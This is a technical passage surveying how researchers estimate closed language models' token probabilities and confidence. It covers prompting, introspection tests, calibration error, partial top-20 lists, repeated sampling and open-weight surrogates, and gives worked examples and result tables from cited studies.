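| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The tuned model scored 11 percentage points higher when asked the right question than when judged by its log probabilities, but with another reasonable question it did no better than chance. A researcher studying a closed model can try several wordings on items with known answers and keep the best one, but Kauf and colleagues found that a prompt that suits one model may fail on another. This makes it hard to compare models by asking them all the same question. All three models were small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of the risk of relying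 on one prompt than of how a current GPT model would do.

Log probabilities also need care, because the result can depend on whether researchers compare a single word or the whole sentence. In a second experiment, a sentence about a girl with "a little beak" followed either a sentence saying that she had dressed up as a canary or one that did not explain the beak. The word "beak" was more probable after the canary sentence in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84% of cases, because the models quickly adjusted to the odd word and predicted the rest of the sentence well even without the explanation. Researchers who have the log probability of each token can make either comparison.

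### Whether models can report their own probabilities

Even when a model answers well, it may not be using the same information that drives its predictions. It could have learned facts about English grammar from textbooks and online discussions, much as a person can know the rules of a language without speaking it fluently. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

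They took 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair, as in Hu and Levy's study, they compared the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences with the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers to a question about those sentences. They used eight prompts.

Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about individual pairs because they mostly made different mistakes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%.

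Low agreement does not rule out some introspection, so Song and colleagues designed a stricter test. If model A has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a near-identical model B. The comparison with B is essential because two models trained on similar text will share most of their preferences, so A's answers will match A's probabilities to some extent even if A can't inspect them. The closest pairs were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

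The researchers ran this test on the 294 sentence pairs where the models had disagreed. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers were informative. But they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

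Predicting a word might require less self-knowledge than judging grammar, so the team repeated the test with 4,000 word choices. A quarter came from Wikipedia and a quarter from recent news. The rest were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer for models to agree on. Again, a model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than other models' probabilities did, even when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

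Hu and Levy's conclusion needs qualifying for large models. On grammar, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when scored by probability, but those with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked. Hu and Levy's largest open model had 3 billion. A current GPT model may therefore answer grammar questions better than its probabilities would suggest. This may partly explain GPT-5's strong results on the *CxMP* benchmark, where researchers could only ask it questions. Such answers are good evidence of what the model can tell a user about English, but poor evidence of the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

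*Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more positive conclusion about introspection. It found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that those models needed special training and that the study did not control for how similar the models were. *Looking Inward* also reports that the models failed to predict some properties of their longer responses and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. Song and colleagues accept that a larger closed model might still pass their test, but the test requires log probabilities, which are unavailable for closed models.

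### Asking for the probabilities themselves

A researcher could also ask the model for its next-word probabilities instead of asking it about grammar. In 2023, when GPT-4 returned no log probabilities, a blogger tried this on GPT-3.5, whose true values were still available. The blogger gave the model worked examples and asked for the five most likely next words with their probabilities.

With the better of two prompts, the model's first choice was actually the most probable word in 56% of cases, and on average only 1.4 of its five words were in the true top five. The much cruder method of letting the model write one word and always assigning it a probability of 57% came closer to the true distribution. The model's stated probabilities did carry some information, since it gave its first word an average of 0.80 when the true top probability was above 0.9 and 0.64 when it was lower. They might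 serve as a rough sign of certainty, but they are no use for calculating surprisal.

### Stated confidence in an answer

Models do better when asked how likely their answer is to be correct. The standard here is calibration: of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Researchers usually measure the gap with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

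ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 80 are right, its ECE is 0.10.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Later results were mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Ni and colleagues found token probabilities worked better for less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. Its own experiments show that the better method can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers stay the same.

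*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

In one set, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at which they will die and states the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models stated a chance of 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true figure was 92.0%.

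Reasoning models did much better on this set. The five in the study, including OpenAI's o3, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right, against 0.48 for the chat models. They also gave more precise numbers, choosing a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% for the chat models.

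The study's comparison with token probabilities is much narrower, covering only GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, since o3 returned no log probabilities. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better. This small advantage is uncertain because the models reasoned before they answered, which inflates the token probability of whatever answer the reasoning reached. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the comparison mainly because they had committed to it in advance.

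In other recent work, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities and 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence across four models, including GPT-4o. Token probabilities had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had first rescaled them to match the models' accuracy, which is only possible with access to the probabilities. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers had accounted for token probabilities.

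*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning, the usual method for reasoning models, state their confidence poorly, and that their stated confidence is usually a worse measure than their token probabilities. This finding and the good results on LifeEval can both be true, despite the apparent conflict. On LifeEval, a model estimates a chance that it can work out from general knowledge of lifespans, which is easier than noticing that it has made a mistake. Michael and colleagues also had no token probabilities for their reasoning models, so they could not test which measure was better.

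Researchers can also combine the two methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model begins to state its confidence as "0." and the researcher reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The confidence is then

c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

summed over the digits 0 to 9. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.89. A user who saw only the text would read "0.8" on most runs and "0.9" on others. This would work on GPT-4o, whose list of 20 tokens has room for all ten digits, but not on GPT-6.2.

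This is consistent with Hu and Levy, because confidence in an answer and the probability of a text are different quantities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and poorly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse. Suppose a user asks a chat model for the capital of Australia. The model might start its reply with "Canberra" with a probability of 0.55, or with "The" with a probability of 0.40, on the way to "The capital is Canberra". Both replies are right, so the model would be right about 95% of the time, and a stated confidence of 95% would be well calibrated. The 0.55 would also be correct, as the probability that the reply starts with "Canberra".

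A psycholinguist wants the second kind of number, which measures the model itself. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 after "The keys to the cabinet", no fact about keys or cabinets makes 0.30 right or wrong. There is no particular reason to expect that training a model to state its confidence more accurately would also make it report this probability correctly.

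## Reconstructing probabilities from partial lists and repeated samples

Researchers can try to work out a model's probabilities from its output instead of asking the model about them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and anyone can send any model, including GPT-6.2, the same prompt thousands of times and count the answers. Both methods work well for one-word answers. For a reasoning model, counting answers is the better measurement even when log probabilities are available. But neither method is a practical replacement for prompt scoring, because scoring a ten-token sentence can take 9,000 requests or more.

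### Tokens missing from the list

OpenAI's API lists 20 tokens from a vocabulary of more than 200,000, or about 0.01%, as Sneiderman (2026) points out in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*. Those 20 tokens usually hold far more than 0.01% of the probability, since a few tokens tend to have most of it.

A researcher can still set an upper bound on the probability of a token missing from the list. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had to do this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared the opinions in nine language models' answers with those of the American public. They gave the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and read the log probability of each answer letter. OpenAI's API returned up to 100 tokens at the time, and the API of another provider, AI21 Labs, returned up to 10, so an answer letter could be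 missing from the list.

A missing letter cannot be more probable than the last token on the list, and it cannot have more probability than the listed tokens leave over:

p(unlisted) ≤ min(lowest listed p, 1 − sum of listed p)

Suppose the probabilities of the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.97, and the least probable has 0.002. The unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.03, but none can have more than 0.002, because the list contains the most probable tokens. The remainder sets the limit only when it is smaller than the lowest listed probability. If the listed probabilities added up to 0.9995, an unlisted token could have at most 0.0005.

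Santurkar and colleagues gave each missing answer the ceiling, which they noted is an upper bound on its true probability. Other researchers use zero. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested how models interpret phrases such as "highly likely". A model might read that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, then give a number from 0 to 100 for how probable Maria thinks this is. For three OpenAI models, the researchers collected the probabilities of the numbers that appeared among the top 20 tokens, which in effect gave every other number a probability of zero.

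They put the remaining probability in a separate category instead of rescaling the listed numbers' probabilities to add up to 1. This is good practice because it shows how much of the distribution is unaccounted for. When numbers received less of the probability, words such as "Given" and "The" tended to appear in the list, presumably because the model was going to write a sentence before giving its number.

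A third option is to assign the same surprisal to every unlisted token. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) test whether a particular model wrote a text. One version of their score treats every probability below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 0.001, no token can have a surprisal above 10 bits. They introduced the floor to prove guarantees about error rates, but it would also suit a partial list. If the lowest of the 20 entries is below 0.001, every unlisted token is too, so each gets a surprisal of about 10 bits. However, their score also includes a correction that depends on the probabilities of all the tokens below the floor, which a partial list doesn't provide.

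Giving missing tokens a probability of zero instead of their ceiling hardly affects an average, but it can greatly change a surprisal. Suppose a model rates a text from 1 to 5, and the list gives "5" a probability of 0.60, "4" a probability of 0.25 and "3" a probability of 0.05. The ratings "2" and "1" are missing, and each has a probability of at most 0.002, the ceiling. The average rating is 4.61 if the missing ratings get zero and 4.60 if they get the ceiling. But the surprisal of "1" is infinite with zero and 9 bits with the ceiling, and the true value could be 10 bits or 20.

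OpenAI's placeholder of −9999 for sampled tokens below the top 20 causes a similar problem. A program that treats it as a real log probability will give the whole text a score of about −10,000, whatever the other tokens are.

The ceiling is more useful for comparing two words. If "are" is on the list and "is" is not, then "are" is more probable. If "are" has a probability of 0.30 and the ceiling for "is" is 0.002, then "are" is at least 150 times as probable. The comparison fails only when both words are missing from the list.

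Researchers could once use logit bias to get exact log probabilities for unlisted tokens. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes how to find the smallest bias that makes a token the most probable one, which gives the gap between its original log probability and the top token's. Quicker methods read the biased log probabilities directly, but these stopped working when OpenAI changed the API so that logit bias no longer affected the log probabilities it returned.

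### Studies that work with short lists

A short list is enough for some studies. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. The scale ran from one to four stars, so a list of the five most probable tokens could include every score. Earlier studies had asked for each score between 5 and 30 times and averaged the answers, because the average agrees better with expert judgment than a single score does.

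Thelwall and Yang weighted the four scores by their token probabilities instead. The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the results with the average quality score of each article's department. The weighted scores correlated slightly better with this average than the plain scores did. The probabilities also matched fairly closely how often GPT-4o-mini gave each score. Asking the model to state the percentages in words weakened the correlation substantially.

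*Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (Ren, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for signs that a model's training data included a particular collection of texts. The researchers paraphrase the second half of each text and measure how much less probable the paraphrase is than the original. The drop should be larger for texts from the training data, because the model has learned something of their original wording. This method normally requires prompt scoring, so Ren and colleagues also developed a variant for cases where only the predicted token's probability is available. They applied their approach to well-known books with GPT-4o.

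### How reliable the returned numbers are

OpenAI returns log probabilities with many decimal places, but those from newer models are less precise than they look. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use logits with 32-bit precision, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format with much larger gaps between the numbers it can represent.

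The researchers worked this out from the lists alone. All 20 log probabilities at a position are logits minus the same constant, so they searched for a constant that, when added back, turned all 20 into numbers that BF16 can represent. Such a constant is extremely unlikely to exist by chance. They used 100 prompts per model, and for each OpenAI model at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result. They acknowledge in their blog post about the method that they could not check the results independently.

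The gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers grow with the size of the logit. Between 2 and 4, the numbers are about 0.016 apart, a 1.6% difference in probability. Between 16 and 32, they are 0.125 apart, or 13%. Two tokens with slightly different logits can therefore have the same log probability. In the forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a developer posted log probabilities that fit this spacing. Three improbable tokens had values of −19.875, −21.5 and −23.375, all multiples of 0.125.

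Rounding of this size would rarely change the result for a minimal pair whose scores differ by 1.71, as in the invented example of "are" and "is". It matters more when a study relates small differences in surprisal to human responses.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that log probabilities also usually vary when a researcher repeats the same request. Differences in hardware or number format can even change the generated text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) explains that when the two most probable tokens have almost equal logits, rounding can change which one the model picks. Everything after that token may then differ.

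Averaging over repeated requests reduces this noise. Chauvin and colleagues used such averages to detect unannounced changes to hosted models, even changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Their method needed only one output token per request, which made it about 1,000 times cheaper than existing ones. A researcher who collects data over several weeks could use the same test to check that the model did not change during that time.

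Some strange values probably come from misreading the list. The developer who opened the GPT-4.1 thread had asked for a score from 1 to 10 in a structured format. The model nearly always answered 8, but in the list, "8" had a probability of about 0.00000000001 and "7" about 0.00000002. Another developer got sensible results from GPT-4.1 on a yes-or-no question, with 90.5% for "no" and 9.5% for "yes". This developer suggested that the first had looked at the wrong position, perhaps at a space before the number.

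The posted probabilities support this explanation. They add up to less than 0.00000002, so the posted list must leave out the token that had nearly all the probability. Adding up the list is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

Even a correctly read probability can depend on details of the prompt. The second developer asked the model whether a cashew apple is a berry. After the developer reworded the instructions and added a space to the answer format, the probability of the model's answer rose to 99.8%. A study that uses such probabilities to measure certainty should try more than one format.

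### Counting repeated samples

When an API returns only text, a researcher can send the same prompt n times and count how often a particular token comes next. If it appears k times, the estimated probability is

p̂ = k / n

and the typical relative error is

√((1 − p) / (n·p))

where p is the true probability. The rarer the token, the more samples the estimate needs:

| True probability | Samples for a 10% error |
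|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |

A 10% error in probability changes surprisal by about 0.14 bits, which would be acceptable for many purposes. But if a token never appears in the samples, its estimated probability is zero and its estimated surprisal is infinite. The researcher can then conclude only that the true probability is below 3/n, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, this ceiling is 0.003. The single list of 20 tokens in the earlier example gave a lower ceiling of 0.002.

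Finding out which of two words is more probable takes far fewer samples than measuring either probability accurately. If "are" has a probability of 0.30 and "is" has 0.06, then 100 samples will contain about 30 instances of "are" and 6 of "is", and "is" will almost never outnumber "are" by chance.

Estimating the probability of a whole sentence takes far more samples than estimating that of a single token. A sentence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of one in ten billion, so waiting for the model to write it is impractical. The researcher has to estimate each token's probability separately, given the tokens before it. At 900 samples per token, which gives each estimate an error of 10%, this takes 9,000 calls. If the errors are independent, the product of the ten estimates has an error of about √10 × 10%, or 32%. Reducing that to 10% would take 90,000 calls.

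Even with the 32% error, scoring two such sentences takes 18,000 calls. Scoring all 67,000 pairs in BLiMP would take about 1.2 billion calls, whereas davinci needed 134,000 requests, which cost roughly $27 in total. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025 as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At that price, 1.2 billion one-token replies to 50-token prompts would cost about $26,000 if the researcher sent each request separately, and larger models cost more.

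These figures also assume that the model continues exactly the text the researcher supplies. Chat models often do not, as gpt-4o-mini's response to "My least favorite" showed. Taking more samples would not correct this, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong probability.

The sampling temperature has to be right as well. At temperature T, the model picks tokens with probabilities

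pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampled tokens follow the ordinary softmax probabilities only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. The top-p setting can also distort the counts by excluding improbable tokens. Researchers should therefore set both to 1, but OpenAI does not allow this on its strongest models, so samples from GPT-6.2 reflect whatever settings OpenAI has chosen.

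### How well sampling works in practice

Kuditipudi and colleagues compared sampled estimates with the true log probabilities of OLMo-7B, an open-weight model, as part of their work on testing whether one model derives from another. The test normally uses log probabilities. Language models memorize recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones, so a derived model should give higher probabilities to texts that came late in the original model's training.

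To see if it would work without them, the researchers took 3 million pieces of training text. They gave OLMo-7B the first 16 tokens of each, sampled the next token up to 16 times, and counted how often it matched the real one:

| Samples per text | Rank correlation with true log probabilities | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.0000006 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.000006 |

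With one sample, every estimate is either 0 or 1. The test still worked because the errors averaged out over 3 million texts. Sampling is therefore reasonable for finding a trend across a very large number of items. It is much less accurate for any single item. For a token with a probability of 0.1, an estimate from 16 samples has a typical error of 75% of the true probability.

Radvand and colleagues tried sampling on a harder task, in which each text needs its own verdict. Their method compares the surprisal of a text with the model's uncertainty at each position to decide whether the model wrote it. They estimated the probabilities from 10, 100 or 1,000 samples per token and compared the results with those from exact probabilities. The table shows the share of texts by Llama 3 8B that the method caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human texts:

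| Probabilities used | News articles | Wikipedia passages | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| 1,000 samples per token | 89% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 samples per token | 86% | 22% | 100% |
| 10 samples per token | 78% | 2% | 100% |

Ten samples per token were enough for stories, but 1,000 were not enough for Wikipedia passages. The researchers suggest that people and models write short factual text in similar ways, so small errors in the estimates can hide the differences between them. At 1,000 samples per token, a 200-token text requires 200,000.

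Radvand and colleagues also calculated how many samples would guarantee their error rates in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their formula requires more than 100 billion samples per token. Their experiments show that most texts need far fewer. However, a researcher studying a closed model has no exact values to compare with, so they cannot easily tell how many samples are enough.

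Some researchers have avoided repeated sampling because of its cost. Belem and colleagues estimated that a reliable distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100 would take hundreds or thousands of calls. For Gemini, which gave them no token probabilities, they therefore took a single answer at temperature 0. This shows the model's top answer but not how probable that answer was.

Some probabilities are too small to estimate with a practical number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested alternatives, including a search for inputs that lead to the rare output. The tests used small transformer models, not a commercial API.

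### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

For reasoning models, sampling is more than a poor substitute for log probabilities. The probability that such a model gives answer a to question x is a sum over all the reasoning texts r that it might write first:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

A log probability returned with the answer would describe only P(a | x, r), where r is the one reasoning text the model wrote. Computing P(a | x) exactly would require a sum over all possible reasoning texts, and there are far too many. But each new run samples a reasoning text with probability P(r | x), so the share of runs that end in a is a direct estimate of P(a | x).

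In the earlier example, the model's reasoning led to B in 60% of runs and to C in 40%, and the matching letter then had a probability of 0.99. If the other letter had a probability of 0.01, the overall probability of B was 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.598. Counting the answers in 100 runs would give about 0.60, with a typical error of 0.049.

With log probabilities, a researcher could average the probability of B over the 100 runs instead of counting answers, but the typical error would fall only to 0.048, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences in the reasoning text between runs. So for questions with short answers, researchers lose little when OpenAI withholds log probabilities from a model that is reasoning.

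Researchers pay more for each sample from a reasoning model, because OpenAI charges for the hidden reasoning. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per run, 900 runs use 1.8 million tokens to measure one probability. Sampling also cannot produce surprisal values for a reasoning model, because the model would reason about how to reply at every word of a supplied sentence. The result would be the probability of a considered answer instead of a prediction of the next word.

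### Measures designed for samples

Many users want to know how sure a model is of its answer, rather than how probable a given text is. Several methods measure this confidence from samples alone, without reconstructing token probabilities.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looks for claims that change from one sample to the next, because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well and vary the details it invents. The method generates a passage, samples more from the same prompt, and scores each sentence of the original by how well the other passages support it. In one version, a language model judges whether each sampled passage supports the sentence.

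The researchers tested it on 238 biographies by text-davinci-003, with 20 extra samples for each. Because that model still returned log probabilities, they could compare the two approaches. The scores below measure how well each method found false sentences, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 |
| Average log probability of the sentence's tokens | 83.2 |
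| Log probability of the least probable token | 87.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a language model as judge | 93.4 |

Repeated samples detected false statements better than the model's token probabilities did. This is plausible because true sentences can contain improbable words, and false sentences can consist entirely of probable ones. The method requires generating 20 extra passages and judging each sentence separately against each passage.

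Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of an answer varies. They sample about ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer to a question about Australia's capital. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. The discrete version only counts them:

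H = −Σ (n_c / N) · log₂(n_c / N)

Here n_c is the number of answers in group c and N is the total. If seven answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer. The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one. The researchers also used the discrete version on biographies written by GPT-4, for which they had no token probabilities, and it detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

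Ten samples may miss some of the meanings a model could produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe et al., 2025) found that the discrete version underestimates the true entropy for this reason, and proposed a correction. By a standard approximation, if a model could produce five meanings, ten samples would give an entropy estimate about 0.3 bits too low.

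More samples do not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors. Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that errors that vary between samples become less common in larger models, while consistent errors stay about as common or increase.

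## Using open-weight models in place of GPT

Researchers who cannot get probabilities from a GPT model can get them from a model with downloadable weights. Some still study GPT and use the open model as a surrogate. GPT writes the answer, and the open model supplies the probability. Others study the open model and hope that the findings also hold for GPT. Surrogates can help predict which questions GPT will get wrong, but they can't show what GPT has learned. Studying an open model gives full access to its probabilities and hidden states, but nobody outside the companies that build closed models can check whether those models work the same way internally.

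### Borrowing another model's confidence

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) wanted to know which of GPT-4's answers to trust, since its API did not then return log probabilities. They gave the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They kept GPT-4's answer and used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence score.

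GPT-4's and Llama 2's answers do not have to match. If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 answers C with a probability of 0.9, then GPT-4's answer gets a score of 0.9. The score therefore measures Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, and it would be the same whatever GPT-4 had answered.

To judge the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues ranked GPT-4's answers by confidence and calculated

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

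where A(c) is GPT-4's accuracy on the most confident fraction c of its answers. Suppose a model gets three of four answers right. If the wrong answer ranks last, the accuracy on the top one, two, three and four answers is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which averages 94%. If the wrong answer ranks first, the average is 48%. Random ranking gives 75% on average, the same as the model's plain accuracy.

The table shows averages over 12 sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and common sense. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last column shows the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

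| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5% | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Stated confidence plus 0.1% of Llama 2's probability | 83.0% | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| Best mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence, sampled repeatedly | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
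| Sampled stated confidence mixed with Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

On its own, the Llama 2 surrogate was barely better than asking GPT-4 how confident it was. It was also badly calibrated, because Llama 2 was a weaker model and its probabilities were too low to match GPT-4's accuracy. On one set of questions, GPT-4 was right 94% of the time and the surrogate's calibration error was 0.37. A user could rank GPT-4's answers by these scores, but a score of 0.6 didn't mean a 60% chance of being right.

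Mixing the two scores worked better. The formula is

c = (1 − α) · c_GPT-4 + α · c_Llama

and the best value of α for GPT-4 was 0.4. Shrivastava and colleagues appear to have chosen it on the same questions they report, which would make the mixture look slightly better than it is. But an α of only 0.001 did nearly as well. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values in total, so most of its answers were tied. With an α of 0.001, two answers that GPT-4 rated at 0.9 and Llama 2 at 0.8 and 0.3 get scores of 0.8999 and 0.8994. That is enough to rank them.

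The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 much more, raising its AUC from 59% to about 72%. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, so nearly any other information was an improvement. Newer reasoning models may gain less from a surrogate, at least on tasks where their stated confidence is reliable, as it was for the models Michael and colleagues tested on LifeEval.

The method works because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. GPT-4's correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse surrogate. GPT-4's average accuracy was 73.5% and the larger Llama 2's was 58.8%, so a correlation of 0.39 means that both are right or both are wrong on roughly 71% of questions, compared with 54% if their errors were unrelated.

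### Scoring GPT's text with an older model

In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) used text-curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model, as a surrogate to compute token probabilities for answers written by gpt-3.5-turbo, whose API returned no log probabilities at the time. The surrogate was also a closed model, but OpenAI's API still returned its log probabilities for the tokens in a prompt. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 models, so anyone repeating this today would need an open-weight model.

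The API listed only five or six probabilities at each position, so Friel and Sanyal used a measure of uncertainty called pseudo-entropy:

H = −Σ (pᵢ / S) · log₂ pᵢ

Here S is the total probability of the listed tokens. The measure equals the entropy of the listed probabilities, after rescaling them to add up to 1, plus log₂(1/S). This extra term adds 0.15 bits if the listed tokens hold 90% of the probability, and 3.3 bits if they hold only 10%. The measure therefore rises when most of the probability is on tokens that the API does not show, which the entropy of the rescaled probabilities alone would not reflect.

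Pseudo-entropy was still a poor way to find false or unsupported claims. On four sets of questions and prompts, the highest pseudo-entropy in an answer gave an average AUROC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. It did best on trivia questions, at 0.61. Friel and Sanyal used it only as a baseline for their own method, which prompts gpt-3.5-turbo, typically five times, to judge whether an answer contains a false or unsupported claim. The share of yes responses had an AUROC of 0.78.

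A better surrogate would probably not have helped much, since text-davinci-003 and davinci-002 gave similar results to text-curie-001. The problem seems to be that a good model's false claims are not especially improbable. On an older collection of machine-written summaries, text-curie-001's probabilities matched human ratings of factual consistency about as well as ChainPoll did. Friel and Sanyal traced this to a few weak systems in the collection that wrote near-gibberish. Gibberish is easy to detect with a surrogate, but gpt-3.5-turbo writes fluent sentences even when they are false.

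### Letting open models decide for GPT-4o

Asking a model to reason step by step uses more tokens and does not always improve its answer. Liu, Xu and Li (2025), in *Token Signature*, tried to predict when it would. They had four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer each question without special instructions and recorded the probabilities of the first 50 tokens. They calculated the Spearman correlation between a token's probability and its position, which is positive if the probabilities tend to rise. Step-by-step reasoning mostly helped on the kinds of question where the probabilities rose.

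For each kind of question, they fitted a classifier on 50 examples to use this correlation to choose between reasoning and answering directly. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they combined the open models' choices in a vote. The two GPT models used 35.8% fewer tokens than with step-by-step reasoning on every question, and they lost little or no accuracy on most of the 14 sets of questions.

The vote failed where the open models and GPT needed different treatment. These are average accuracies for the four open models and the two GPT models:

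| Questions | Open models: direct / step by step | GPT models: direct / step by step | GPT models, following the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 30.2% / 85.6% | 96.4% / 93.9% | 93.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.2% / 27.4% | 48.1% / 51.7% | 47.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 51.4% / 48.8% | 57.6% / 60.8% | 57.6% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 78.3% / 75.0% | 54.7% / 61.8% | 54.8% |

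In each row, reasoning helped one group and hurt the other, so the vote picked the worse option for GPT. The StrategyQA result calls for some caution because it is odd for GPT-4o to score below such small models, and the study's method of extracting answers may have contributed. The effect of reasoning also varied among the open models. On one set of logic puzzles, it helped the two Llama models but hurt Mistral and Phi.

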